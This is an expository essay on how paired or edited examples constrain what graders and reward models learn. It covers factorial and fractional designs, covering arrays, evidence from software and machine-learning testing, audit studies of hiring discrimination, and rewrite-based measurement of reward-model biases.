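The second rule, a majority vote, relies on all three factors even though the pairs varied both spurious ones. Its reliance on length is 1 when correctness and tone disagree and 0 when they agree. In every length pair, the designer started from an answer whose correctness and tone agreed, so changing the length never changed the result of the vote. The tone pairs fail to reveal the rule's reliance on tone for the same reason.

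A majority vote over more factors is harder to detect. With 21 factors, a correct answer that starts with every property can lose any ten of the spurious ones and still have 11, which is a majority. The designer could test every combination of up to ten spurious changes without finding a wrong grade.

A linear grader avoids the problem if it must give both members of each pair the same score. It gives each factor the same weight in every cell, so one length pair and one tone pair leave only the intended weights, (1, 0, 0).

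Requiring only that the label stay the same is a much weaker constraint. Starting from zero, gradient descent reached the weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which produce the majority vote. With these weights, a strong answer scores 1. Shortening it lowers the score to ⅔, which is still above the pass mark of ½, so the grade doesn't change.

Equal scores within each pair are not enough for a nonlinear grader either. The formula c × (l + t − lt) scores both members of every pair above equally and all six labelled cells correctly, but it gives a failing score to a correct answer that is short and hesitant.

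### What assumptions save

Statisticians separate main effects, which belong to single factors, from interactions, which arise when the effect of one factor depends on another. Both are easiest to see if each factor is coded as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. Any grader of three factors then has an output of the form

f = β₀ + β₁c + β₂l + β₃t + β₁₂cl + β₁₃ct + β₂₃lt + β₁₂₃clt.

The formula has eight coefficients for eight cells, so by itself it doesn't restrict the values in those cells. If a pass is +1 and a fail is −1, the majority vote is ½(c + l + t − clt), which has a three-way interaction but no two-way ones.

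Assumptions reduce the amount of data needed by removing terms from the model. With k factors, an additive model keeps only the constant and the main effects, so it has k + 1 coefficients. Allowing every two-way interaction adds k(k − 1)/2 more.

| Terms allowed | 3 factors | 10 factors | 20 factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effects only | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Up to two-way interactions | 7 | 56 | 211 |
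| Up to three-way interactions | 8 | 176 | 1,351 |
| All interactions | 8 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Determining all of a model's coefficients takes at least as many cells as coefficients. Changing k factors one at a time gives 2k cells, which is enough for an additive model. With ten factors, however, a model with two-way interactions has 56 coefficients, and these cells provide only 20 equations.

Experimenters usually justify dropping the higher-order interactions by assuming that most outcomes depend mainly on a few main effects and low-order interactions, which ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the sparsity of effects principle. A full two-level design with eight factors has 256 cells, enough to estimate 256 terms. The constant, the eight main effects and the 28 two-way interactions make up only 37 of these, and the other 219 are higher-order interactions that are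 probably small.

Another kind of assumption can reduce the number of labelled answers needed by far more. If a grader never lowers a grade because an answer gains one of the listed properties, two labelled answers are enough to determine the rule for any number of factors. One is a correct answer with none of the other properties, labelled as a pass, and the other is a wrong answer with all of them, labelled as a fail. Every other correct answer only adds properties to the first, so it must also pass, and every other wrong answer only removes properties from the second, so it must also fail. For the three-factor grader, these two answers are the two cells that the pairs missed. But the assumption can be false, since the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave padded answers lower grades.

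### Half-fractions and aliasing

A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of the cells. In the notation of Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a half-fraction studies k + 1 two-level factors in 2ᵏ runs, half the number in the full design. The standard way to build one for three factors A, B and C is to run every combination of A and B and set C = AB. With correctness as A, length as B and tone as C, the designer writes four kinds of answer:

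| Correctness (A) | Length (B) | Tone (C = AB) | Intended grade | Length × tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | pass (+1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | pass (+1) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | fail (−1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | fail (−1) | −1 |

Unlike the six answers from the pairs, these four include the correct answer that is short and hesitant, so they rule out the majority vote. They also determine all four coefficients of an additive model.

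The last two columns of the table are identical, however. A grader that ignores correctness and passes an answer whenever its tone matches its length gives the intended grade in all four rows. The main effect of correctness is aliased with the interaction between length and tone, which means that their effects can't be estimated separately from this design. Length is likewise aliased with the interaction between correctness and tone, and tone with the interaction between correctness and length. The four outputs determine only the sums β₁ + β₂₃, β₂ + β₁₃, β₃ + β₁₂ and β₀ + β₁₂₃.

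One more answer can break an alias. The school already has wrong, short, hesitant answers labelled "fail", and these rule out the grader that matches tone to length, because it would pass them. Adding them brings the data to five of the eight cells. The other three cells are still empty, so 2³ = 8 rules fit, including the one that passes any answer that is both long and confident.

The aliasing in the school's original data is worse, because the main effects are aliased with one another. Rocke gives the example of a chemist who runs a reaction either at 250° with 1.0% catalyst or at 200° with 1.5%, and so can't tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed the yield.

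The resolution of a design describes how bad its aliasing is. For designs built by holding products of factors constant, resolution is the number of factors in the shortest constant product. The half-fraction above has resolution three because the product of all three factors is +1 in every row. *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* (2015) credits the idea to Box and Hunter in 1961.

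| Resolution | Example | Main effects can be aliased with | Two-way interactions can be aliased with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| III | 3 factors, 4 cells | Two-way interactions | Main effects |
| IV | 4 factors, 8 cells | Three-way interactions | Other two-way interactions |
| V | 5 factors, 16 cells | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |

A resolution V design therefore gives clean estimates of every main effect and two-way interaction if the higher interactions are negligible. Connor and Young (1961) published a collection of designs with this property in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* and stated the assumption in their preface.

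### Covering arrays

A tester who wants to expose mistakes but not estimate every effect needs fewer cells. A covering array of strength t is a list of cells in which any t factors take every combination of their values at least once. The half-fraction is a covering array of strength 2, since any two of its columns contain all four pairs of signs. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for software testers, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) use the opposite half to test three on-off switches.

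*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures a dataset by the share of possible t-way combinations it contains. For the grader's inputs, the school's original answers contain 6 of the 12 possible pairs of values and 2 of the 8 triples. Adding the single-factor edits brings the totals to all 12 pairs and 6 of the triples, but this still doesn't exclude the majority vote. Covering every pair therefore doesn't rule out a mistake that depends on three factors.

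Covering every pair takes surprisingly few cells. Ten are enough for 126 binary factors, and the construction is simple enough to check by hand:

1. Make the first row all zeros.
2. Give each factor a different column of nine entries for the remaining rows, with exactly five ones in each. There are 126 ways to choose five positions out of nine.
3. Take any two factors. The first row gives the pair 0, 0.
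4. Their columns have five ones each in only nine rows, so they share a row with a one, which gives 1, 1.
5. The columns differ but have equally many ones, so each has a one where the other has a zero. This gives 1, 0 and 0, 1.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the general result. The smallest number of rows that covers all pairs of k factors is the least n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉), the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ items from n − 1, is at least k. Ten factors need 6 rows, twenty need 8, and a million need only 24.

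For a fixed t, the minimum number of rows grows roughly with the logarithm of k, much like the number of environments in Lee and colleagues' identifiability result. The minimum grows faster with t. With ten factors, covering all triples takes 12 rows and covering all groups of four takes 24. So few rows are enough because each one covers many combinations. For example, each setting of 34 switches contains 5,984 triples, and Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 of the roughly 17 billion possible settings cover every triple.

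But a set of tests can include every pair of factor settings and still be too small to estimate each factor's effect. For seven factors, JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* compares an eight-row resolution III design with a six-row covering array. Both include every pair, but only the eight-row design can determine the eight coefficients of an additive model. If a grader could follow any rule, training it on six labelled cells out of 1,024 would leave 2¹⁰¹⁸ rules consistent with the labels.

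A covering array gives a narrower guarantee. If a grader goes wrong whenever at most t factors take particular values, at least one row will expose the mistake. Whether that is enough depends on how many factors real mistakes involve.

### Evidence from software

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compares them with records of failures in other software. It counts the conditions needed to trigger each failure. The 2010 guide adds two more kinds of software. The table gives the share of failures that a given number of conditions or fewer could trigger.

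| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

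The share of failures that need more than two conditions ranges from 3% to 47%, although researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software. No failure needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several later studies, tests covering all groups of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It adds that such tests don't guarantee finding every defect.

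The records probably understate complex failures. Only 109 of 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions involved, and a failure that needs a rare combination of conditions may never have happened to anyone who would report it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that a tester can never know in advance how many factors the remaining faults involve.

The pattern may not extend to trained models. The 2010 guide suggests that complex failures may be rare because programs contain few complex branches. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% tested one variable and 94% tested at most two. A neural network has no such short conditions, since its output can depend on all its inputs together.

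### Evidence from machine learning

Language models nevertheless seem to depend mostly on low-order interactions between words. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) treat each word of a text as a binary factor, either visible or masked, and expand the model's output into the same kind of sum of products as the grader's. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, masking "never" turns a positive review into a negative one, so the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is visible. Most of the important interactions they found involved fewer than five words.

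In a follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) approximated a model's output on film reviews of 256 to 512 words with only about 200 terms. A 256-word review has 32,640 pairs of words, before counting larger groups, so nearly all possible interactions were negligible. An additive approximation stopped improving well short of this accuracy. The important interactions also tended to be nested. On average, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one word from an important group were also important.

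Nesting makes high-order interactions easier to find, because a search can build on the smaller groups. But the majority vote has a three-way interaction and no two-way ones, so a search that started from important pairs would miss it. An approximation that is good on average can also miss such an interaction. The additive part of the majority vote, which omits the interaction, explains three quarters of the variance in the output across the eight cells. Word masks also differ from semantic factors such as length and tone, which affect many words at once.

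Training doesn't always favour simple interactions. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments that pushed networks towards interactions of different orders. The networks pushed towards high-order interactions reached almost zero error on the training data but had the largest gap between training and validation error. A developer could notice that gap on ordinary held-out data, unless the combinations missing from the training data were also missing from the held-out data.

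Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, tested combinations of changes more directly. They asked four models 1,500 questions about images, altering both the images and the wording. They used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore has 20 altered images and 20 altered wordings, which can be combined in 400 ways.

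The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of changes on 26% to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question had a few misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made together. It still answered correctly under all 25 combinations of changes at maximum strength.

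Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations failed, though, and 400 attempts per question give even a rare failure many chances to occur. If each combination had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about a third of the questions would fail at least once. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so they weren't mostly random noise. They are better evidence that many questions have harmful combinations than that interactions usually matter.

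Pairwise covering arrays were a poor way to find these failures. With 25 tests per question, they found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Tests that began with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and tests in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Knowing which combinations tend to cause failures helped more than covering combinations evenly. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes that testers typically combine covering arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling, because a fault may involve more factors than the array is designed to cover in combination.

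*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects to combinatorial tests of AI systems on statistical grounds. A covering array gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail in use. This is less of a problem for a designer who wants to know what a model relies on, because the combinations for which the intended grader and a majority vote give different results may be rare in ordinary data. Assigning the factors at random would also produce some of these combinations, but which ones would be left to chance.

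### The list comes first

The number of factors in an interaction depends partly on how the designer describes them. Wan and Wang could have treated each question as having two factors, the version of the image and the version of the wording. Covering all pairs would then have taken all 400 combinations. Their covering arrays instead used four factors, the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the wording change, and needed only 25 combinations. A failure that counts as a two-way interaction under the first description can count as a four-way interaction under the second.

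*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) calls a pairwise test set complete only with respect to a chosen partitioning of the inputs. Even a full factorial design has this limitation. For example, a designer might write answers for all eight combinations of correctness, length and tone, but lay out every correct answer neatly and every wrong one untidily. Adding neatness as a factor gives 16 combinations, of which the data cover only eight. A grader that uses only neatness would therefore grade every answer in the data correctly.

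## Factors the designer did not list

Neatness was an omitted factor. The designer never thought of varying it separately, so the grader was free to rely on it.

A bundled edit fails in a different way. It changes a second factor along with the intended one, which can make a sound grader worse. In one case, shortening an answer also removed a necessary step.

### Length and detail in one edit

Suppose that part of the mark rewards students for showing their working. Detail is then a core factor, and length is still spurious. The designer shortens answers to make pairs, but every cut removes equal amounts of length and detail. In the order length, detail, the difference vector is (1, 1), and equal scores require

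w_length + w_detail = 0.

The intended weights, (0, 1), break this rule. To see what training chooses instead, let length l and detail d each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and let the mark equal d exactly. Ordinary least squares would find the intended weights and make no errors. Under the constraint, the prediction has to be a(d − l) for some number a, and its mean squared error is

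(1 − a)² + a² + 1.6a(1 − a).

This is smallest at a = ½. The grader therefore gives half the credit it should for detail and takes off marks for length. Its error is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for giving everyone the average mark.

Adding more pairs can make the result worse. If some cuts remove only half as much detail as length, their difference vector is (1, ½), and the two equations together force both weights to zero. More labelled answers can't fix this, because the constraint excludes the intended weights however strongly the labels support them. Replacing the constraint with a penalty on unequal scores would at least let the labels influence the weights.

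Label-flipping pairs have a similar weakness. An editor who creates a contradiction by inserting "not" changes both the meaning and the wording, so a model can learn to predict the new label from either. This is probably how edits strengthened the negation shortcut in Joshi and He's experiments.

Bundling also makes it hard to measure each factor's effect. If a rewrite adds one unit of length and one of detail, and a linear grader's score rises by 3, the weights on length and detail could be 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or −2 and 5. Social scientists who study discrimination have argued about this problem for decades.

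### Matched job applicants

In an audit study of hiring, researchers send two testers with matched qualifications, one black and one white, to apply for the same job. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, reviewed the results from three American cities:

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the black tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
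| Chicago | 197 | 11.2% | 74.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 16.6% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Denver | 145 | 15.8% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Heckman emphasises that employers treated the two testers alike in 75% to 87% of audits, and sees only a slight preference for whites. But in most of those audits neither tester got the job, which is little evidence about the effect of race. The difference in Washington was more than slight, with white testers succeeding in about 36% of audits and black testers in about 22%.

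His objection to the method itself is stronger. The testers in a pair may differ in ways besides race that employers notice and researchers don't. The Denver results suggest this. One pair accounted for 10 of the 12 audits in which only the black tester got the job, and the white tester in that pair was never the only one to get the job in their 53 audits. Something about those two testers may have affected the results, although they may also have applied to unusual employers.

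Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the critique that Heckman and Peter Siegelman published in 1993. Suppose an employer offers a wage equal to a worker's productivity plus an amount γ if the worker is black, so that a negative γ means discrimination. The average difference within pairs is then

γ + (average unlisted productivity of black testers − average unlisted productivity of white testers).

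As with the sum of two weights, researchers observe the total and can't tell how much of it is γ. Heckman and Siegelman also noted that trainers in a prominent set of audits had told testers about pervasive discrimination in the United States, which might have changed how the testers behaved in interviews.

Correspondence studies replace testers with written applications from fictitious people. Employers can still guess at what an application leaves out, and their guesses may differ by race. Neumark points out that American rules forbid employers from acting on such guesses, so the total difference in treatment still measures what the law counts as discrimination. But it doesn't separate dislike of a group from assumptions about its productivity. Whether combining the two is a problem depends on the question the study is meant to answer.

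### Equal averages, unequal spread

Even if the unlisted qualities have the same average in both groups, a difference in their spread can mislead an audit, because employers usually make a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose an employer adds an applicant's listed and unlisted qualities and hires anyone whose total reaches a fixed standard, regardless of race. The unlisted qualities average zero in both groups, but their variance is 2.25 among white applicants and 1 among black applicants. (Heckman uses these two variances in his own illustration.) If the unlisted qualities are normally distributed, the hiring rates depend on how strong the researchers make the listed qualifications:

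| Listed qualifications | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit below the standard | 25% | 16% |
| One unit above the standard | 75% | 84% |

A study using weak applications would find discrimination against black applicants, and one using strong applications would find it against white applicants, even though the employer applies the same rule to everyone. A difference in spread can also offset real discrimination in the results. Heckman concludes that audits can find discrimination when none exists and miss it when it does.

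The same thing could happen to a designer who tests a pass-or-fail grader on pairs of original and rewritten answers. Rewriting answers in a confident tone might leave their clarity unchanged on average but make it more variable. A grader whose decisions depended on clarity but not tone would then pass more of the weak answers after the rewrite and fewer of the strong ones. Comparing numerical scores instead of grades would avoid this if the score rises in proportion to clarity.

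Neumark's solution is to vary the listed qualifications as well. In the example, improving them by one unit moves the average white applicant 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations closer to being hired, and the average black applicant one standard deviation closer. The ratio of the two effects shows that the spread is 1.5 times as large among white applicants. Once researchers correct for this, any gap that remains is discrimination.

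The method assumes that distributions are normal and that a given qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. The second assumption is disputable. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 CVs, half with names common among white Americans and half with names common among African Americans. CVs with African-American names received far fewer callbacks, and better credentials helped them less. The callback rates that the researchers predicted from the CVs had a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points for white names and 3.7 for African-American names.

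Bertrand and Mullainathan interpret this as employers paying less attention to black applicants' credentials, or discounting them. Under Neumark's assumption, a weaker response would instead suggest a wider spread in unlisted qualities. To correct for spread, an analyst has to rule out that employers discount the credentials, though Neumark notes that data on several qualifications allow a partial test.

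### What a name signals

A more obvious problem with the CV experiment is that an employer who reads "Latoya" may infer a poor background as well as a race. If employers cared only about class, the pairs of CVs would measure only the effect of class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated this objection. Using birth records, they calculated, for each name, the share of babies whose mothers had finished high school. It averaged about 92% for the white names, 61% for the African-American women's names and 67% for the African-American men's names, so the names did differ in class. But within each of the four combinations of race and sex, names with more educated mothers tended to get fewer callbacks. Among the African-American women's names, for instance, Aisha had the most educated mothers and the lowest callback rate, 2.2%, while Latonya had the least educated mothers and a rate of 9.1%.

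This is weak evidence against the class explanation, because each group had only eight or nine names with usable records and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The researchers also found that a better address raised callbacks by about the same amount for both races. If African-American names mainly signalled poverty, they argue, a good address should have helped applicants with those names more.

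Employers act on what they believe about names, which birth records of actual mothers don't measure. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues measured these beliefs in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), asking 11,530 people across five studies for their impressions of 1,000 names. Respondents associated white and Asian names with the most education and income, then black names, then Hispanic names. Even when respondents in one study were told each person's education, they placed people with black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university. However, the surveys asked people to think about class, which an employer skimming CVs might not do.

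Choosing different names may not separate race from class either. Gaddis (2017) found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal* that people are less likely to recognise a name as black if highly educated black mothers give it more often, as with Jalen and Nia. A researcher who picks such names to remove the class signal therefore also weakens the race signal.

Crabtree and colleagues describe two ways to treat assumptions about class when measuring racial discrimination. If people treat black applicants worse partly because they assume those applicants are poor, then the assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing it would hide some of the effect. If the researcher wants the effect of race at a fixed level of class, the class signal confounds the estimate. They don't think either view is right in general. A designer who varies tone has a similar choice, because a confident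 answer may persuade a grader that the student understands the subject. The designer has to decide whether to count that inference as part of the grader's reliance on tone.

### Beliefs that change along with one phrase

Names show that a pair can differ in a single word and still change several things in the reader's mind. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give this problem a formal definition. Let Z be the phrase that the researcher varies, and let Bᵢ(Z) be what respondent i believes about the background of the story after reading it. Two versions are information equivalent if

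Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every respondent i.

Dafoe and colleagues expect this to fail whenever the phrase is informative about anything else. Most European countries are democracies, so a reader who learns that an unnamed country is a democracy should think it more likely to be in Europe. In general, a reader who knows how the world works will update on every attribute that correlates with the one in the text. The reader's beliefs then contain the same correlations that make ordinary data hard to interpret, even though the researcher assigned the phrase at random.

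To test this, the researchers asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some were told the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background attributes, including the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States, as they had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would not treat them as results of the present government. These are placebo questions, since both groups should give the same answers if the versions are information equivalent. In the basic version of the survey, the groups gave different answers to all ten.

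Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, made almost no difference.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those attributes and closely related ones, but rarely removed them. Large differences remained on region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
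- Writing a chance event into the story worked best. All respondents read that a gunman had shot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president died and the army took over, and in the other the president survived and so did the democracy. The differences were much smaller on most attributes, including some that the second remedy had stated outright.

The bias did not change the main conclusion. In all three versions of the story, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the estimated effect was slightly larger when chance had decided the form of government. A failed placebo test shows that something else changed, but that change may have little effect on the answer.

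People can draw conclusions from chance events too. In another experiment, respondents read that a firm allocated free childcare places by lottery and that they had won or lost. Winners and losers still formed different beliefs about the firm, though the difference was smaller than in a version without the lottery. The researchers suggest that losers may have inferred that there were very few places. This approach also doesn't work for some factors, such as race, because it is hard to imagine an event that assigns them at random.

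Stating more background facts has limits too. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study of attitudes to welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. They found that adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker evened out beliefs across names about job history and criminal record, but not about whether the applicant grew up poor or would soon have another child. A long list of facts can also make the story unbelievable.

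A language model that grades answers may similarly infer a student's ability from tone, because it learned from text in which tone, knowledge and effort are correlated. Changing only the hedges in an answer might therefore change its estimate of the student's ability. This is just one of the ways tone affects the output if the designer only wants the grade to stay the same, but it is a problem if the designer wants to know why the grade changed.

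### Edited images

When designers use a machine to make pairs, it may change several factors together because it learned from the same data the pairs are meant to correct. Suppose an editing network learns from the school's original data to turn hesitant answers into confident ones. Every confident answer in that data is also long, so making a hesitant answer resemble them includes lengthening it.

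In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) study this problem for images. They assume that the attributes of an image, such as shape and colour, don't influence one another, so any dependence between them comes from shared causes, called confounders. Their measure of confounding between two attributes then equals twice the mutual information, the amount that knowing one attribute tells you about the other. For two evenly balanced binary attributes that agree in 95% of images, the measure is 1.43 bits. It would be 0 if the attributes were independent and 2 if they always agreed.

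Halving the correlation between the attributes in the example, from 0.9 to 0.45, cuts this measure by almost four fifths, from 1.43 bits to 0.30. A dataset with a moderate correlation is therefore much less confounded, by this measure, than the correlation suggests. Reddy and colleagues describe the measure as proportional to the correlation, but their derivation doesn't establish that.

Their editing method starts from CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched examples. They add training terms that distinguish the attributes an edit should change from those it should keep, and they say the method can work at about 95% confounding. But the method needs labels for the attributes, and the added terms don't protect unlabelled ones, so an edit may change those too.

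### Rewriting a text twice

Language models now generate most textual pairs, and they change more than the designer asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting a text for another purpose, so the original and its rewrite differed in spelling as well as in the target attribute.

RATE is a method for measuring how much a reward model relies on an attribute. It compares the first rewrite with a second one that reverses it:

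1. Take a text that has the attribute, such as a positive tone.
2. Ask a language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to put the attribute back into the rewritten text.
4. Subtract the reward for the first rewrite from the reward for the second.

For texts that lack the attribute, the procedure adds it first and then removes it, and the subtraction runs the other way. Averaging over all the texts gives the estimate. The spelling correction is present in both rewrites, so it cancels. (Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea in their tests of list formatting and jargon.)

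Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change a reward model's score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. Two rewrites, the first beginning "Great to see" and the second "It was great to see", both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the opening vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

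The same pattern held across the dataset. As the researchers added more errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, the estimates from single rewrites and from comparing average rewards without rewriting both grew more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

In another test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. They chose samples of 9,374 reviews with increasingly strong links between length and positive sentiment. As the link grew stronger, the estimate from the simple comparison changed a great deal. Single rewrites gave estimates close to zero that drifted slightly negative, and RATE's estimates did not change.

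### Errors that do not cancel

The proof that RATE's estimates are correct on average assumes that a rewrite's unintended changes do not depend on whether it adds or removes the attribute, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of everything else without interacting with it.

The bundle of length and detail violates the requirement that unintended changes be the same in both directions. Suppose a language model lengthens an answer whenever it adds detail and shortens the answer whenever it removes detail. In the order length, detail, spelling errors, the three versions of a long, detailed answer with errors might be:

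| Version | Length | Detail | Spelling errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First rewrite, detail removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rewrite, detail restored | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original minus the first rewrite is (1, 1, 1). The second rewrite minus the first is (1, 1, 0). Rewriting twice removes spelling from the comparison, but length and detail still change together, so the estimate is the sum of their weights.

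Reber and colleagues also use the second rewrite as a check. If a rewrite changed only the target attribute, reversing it should restore the original distribution of rewards. When they rewrote a set of chatbot answers twice for sentiment, the distribution shifted, which revealed unintended changes. But this check can miss the changes that RATE fails to cancel. In the table, the second rewrite restores the original length, so if the original had no spelling errors, the reward would return to its starting value and a designer would see no sign of a problem.

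The assumption that effects add can also fail. Suppose a reward model penalises hedging in polished answers but not in careless ones. Both of the rewrites that RATE compares are polished, so it would measure a penalty that the model doesn't apply to the careless originals.

Both film-review tests used an attribute whose true effect was about zero, and the unintended change in the first was the correction of typing errors, which GPT-4o makes whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The tests are good evidence that RATE removes errors of that kind, but much weaker evidence about attributes like detail or helpfulness, where adding the attribute may naturally lengthen the text. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions for the method to work, and acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for the quality of a rewrite. They recommend reading the rewrites and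 refining the instructions.

### Fixing one bias and checking another

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that much of the "length bias" reported in reward models may come from the evaluation data, in which longer answers also differ in other ways.

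Correcting some attributes in a reward model may affect others. NCSOFT built a reward model to address several suspected biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

This could be a case of bundling during training. If the long answers that the developers marked down were usually complex too, the model could have learned to avoid complexity. But bundling in the measurement could produce the same result. Rewriting an answer to make it more complex often makes it longer, so part of the apparent penalty on complexity could be a penalty on length. Testing complexity with rewrites of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

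The comparison also involves two finished models, which may differ in more than the attempt to remove bias. A controlled test would train the same reward model with and without pairs for a single attribute, then measure how much each version relies on a range of other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty had such a control but used no pairs. Reber and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how a reward model's reliance on an attribute carries over to the language model trained with it.

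## Narrowing the choice without a complete list of factors

A designer chooses what to edit when making an edited pair, so edited pairs seldom cover a factor that nobody thought of. Several methods replace the list of spurious factors with something else, such as a second measuring instrument, a set of rival models or a list of core factors. Some of these methods add information that rules out some of the predictors that fit the training data. Others only show that many predictors fit, or pick one by a rule of thumb that may not suit the task.

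### One specimen, two microscopes

In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of prior knowledge about spurious features:

| Level | What the designer knows | How training uses it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | An exact rule that predictions should obey | The model's structure enforces the rule | A chemistry model with built-in molecular symmetries |
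| 2 | Which features are irrelevant, but not as a formula | The designer edits examples or collects special pairs | X-rays of a patient with and without fluid lines |
| 1 | That two conditions differ only in irrelevant ways | Someone measures the same case under both conditions | One specimen under two similar microscopes |
| 0 | Nothing | No pairs are available | None |

They think the problem is probably infeasible at level 0. If one feature causes the label and the label causes another feature, both predict the label, and ordinary training data give no reason to reject either.

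At level 1, nobody has to identify what differs between the conditions. Two images of the same tissue sample might differ in brightness, sharpness or something the laboratory has never noticed. Requiring equal scores for both images excludes predictors whose scores respond to that difference, just as it does for an edited pair. The school could ask students to answer the same question once by hand and once at a keyboard, and these pairs would vary in neatness even though the designer forgot that factor.

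Using pairs instead of a list requires assuming that every difference within a pair is spurious. If students show more working when they type, and working earns marks, the grader learns from the pairs to ignore something it should reward.

Several factors can also change together in natural pairs. If the second microscope always makes an image brighter and blurrier in the same proportion, a thousand specimens constrain a linear predictor no more than one does. The effects of brightness and blur on the predictor's score can cancel within every pair, but the score will still change under a third microscope that makes images brighter and no blurrier. The pairs also don't constrain how the predictor uses features that are the same under both microscopes, such as the laboratory's usual stain.

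The closest Bai and colleagues came to testing pairs from two instruments was to match each image with a similar one from another source. On PACS, a set of images in four styles such as photographs and sketches, these matches raised average test accuracy from 93.7% to 95.3%. On Waterbirds, matching similar-looking images reduced worst-group accuracy from 78.1% to 52.1%, probably because two similar photographs, like two random ones, usually show different birds. Pairing images of the same specimen from two microscopes would avoid that error.

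### Models that fit in different ways

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and force them to differ. Teney and colleagues do this with input gradients, which measure how fast a model's score changes with each part of the input. They penalise pairs of models whose gradients point in similar directions, so the ideal set has gradients at right angles to one another.

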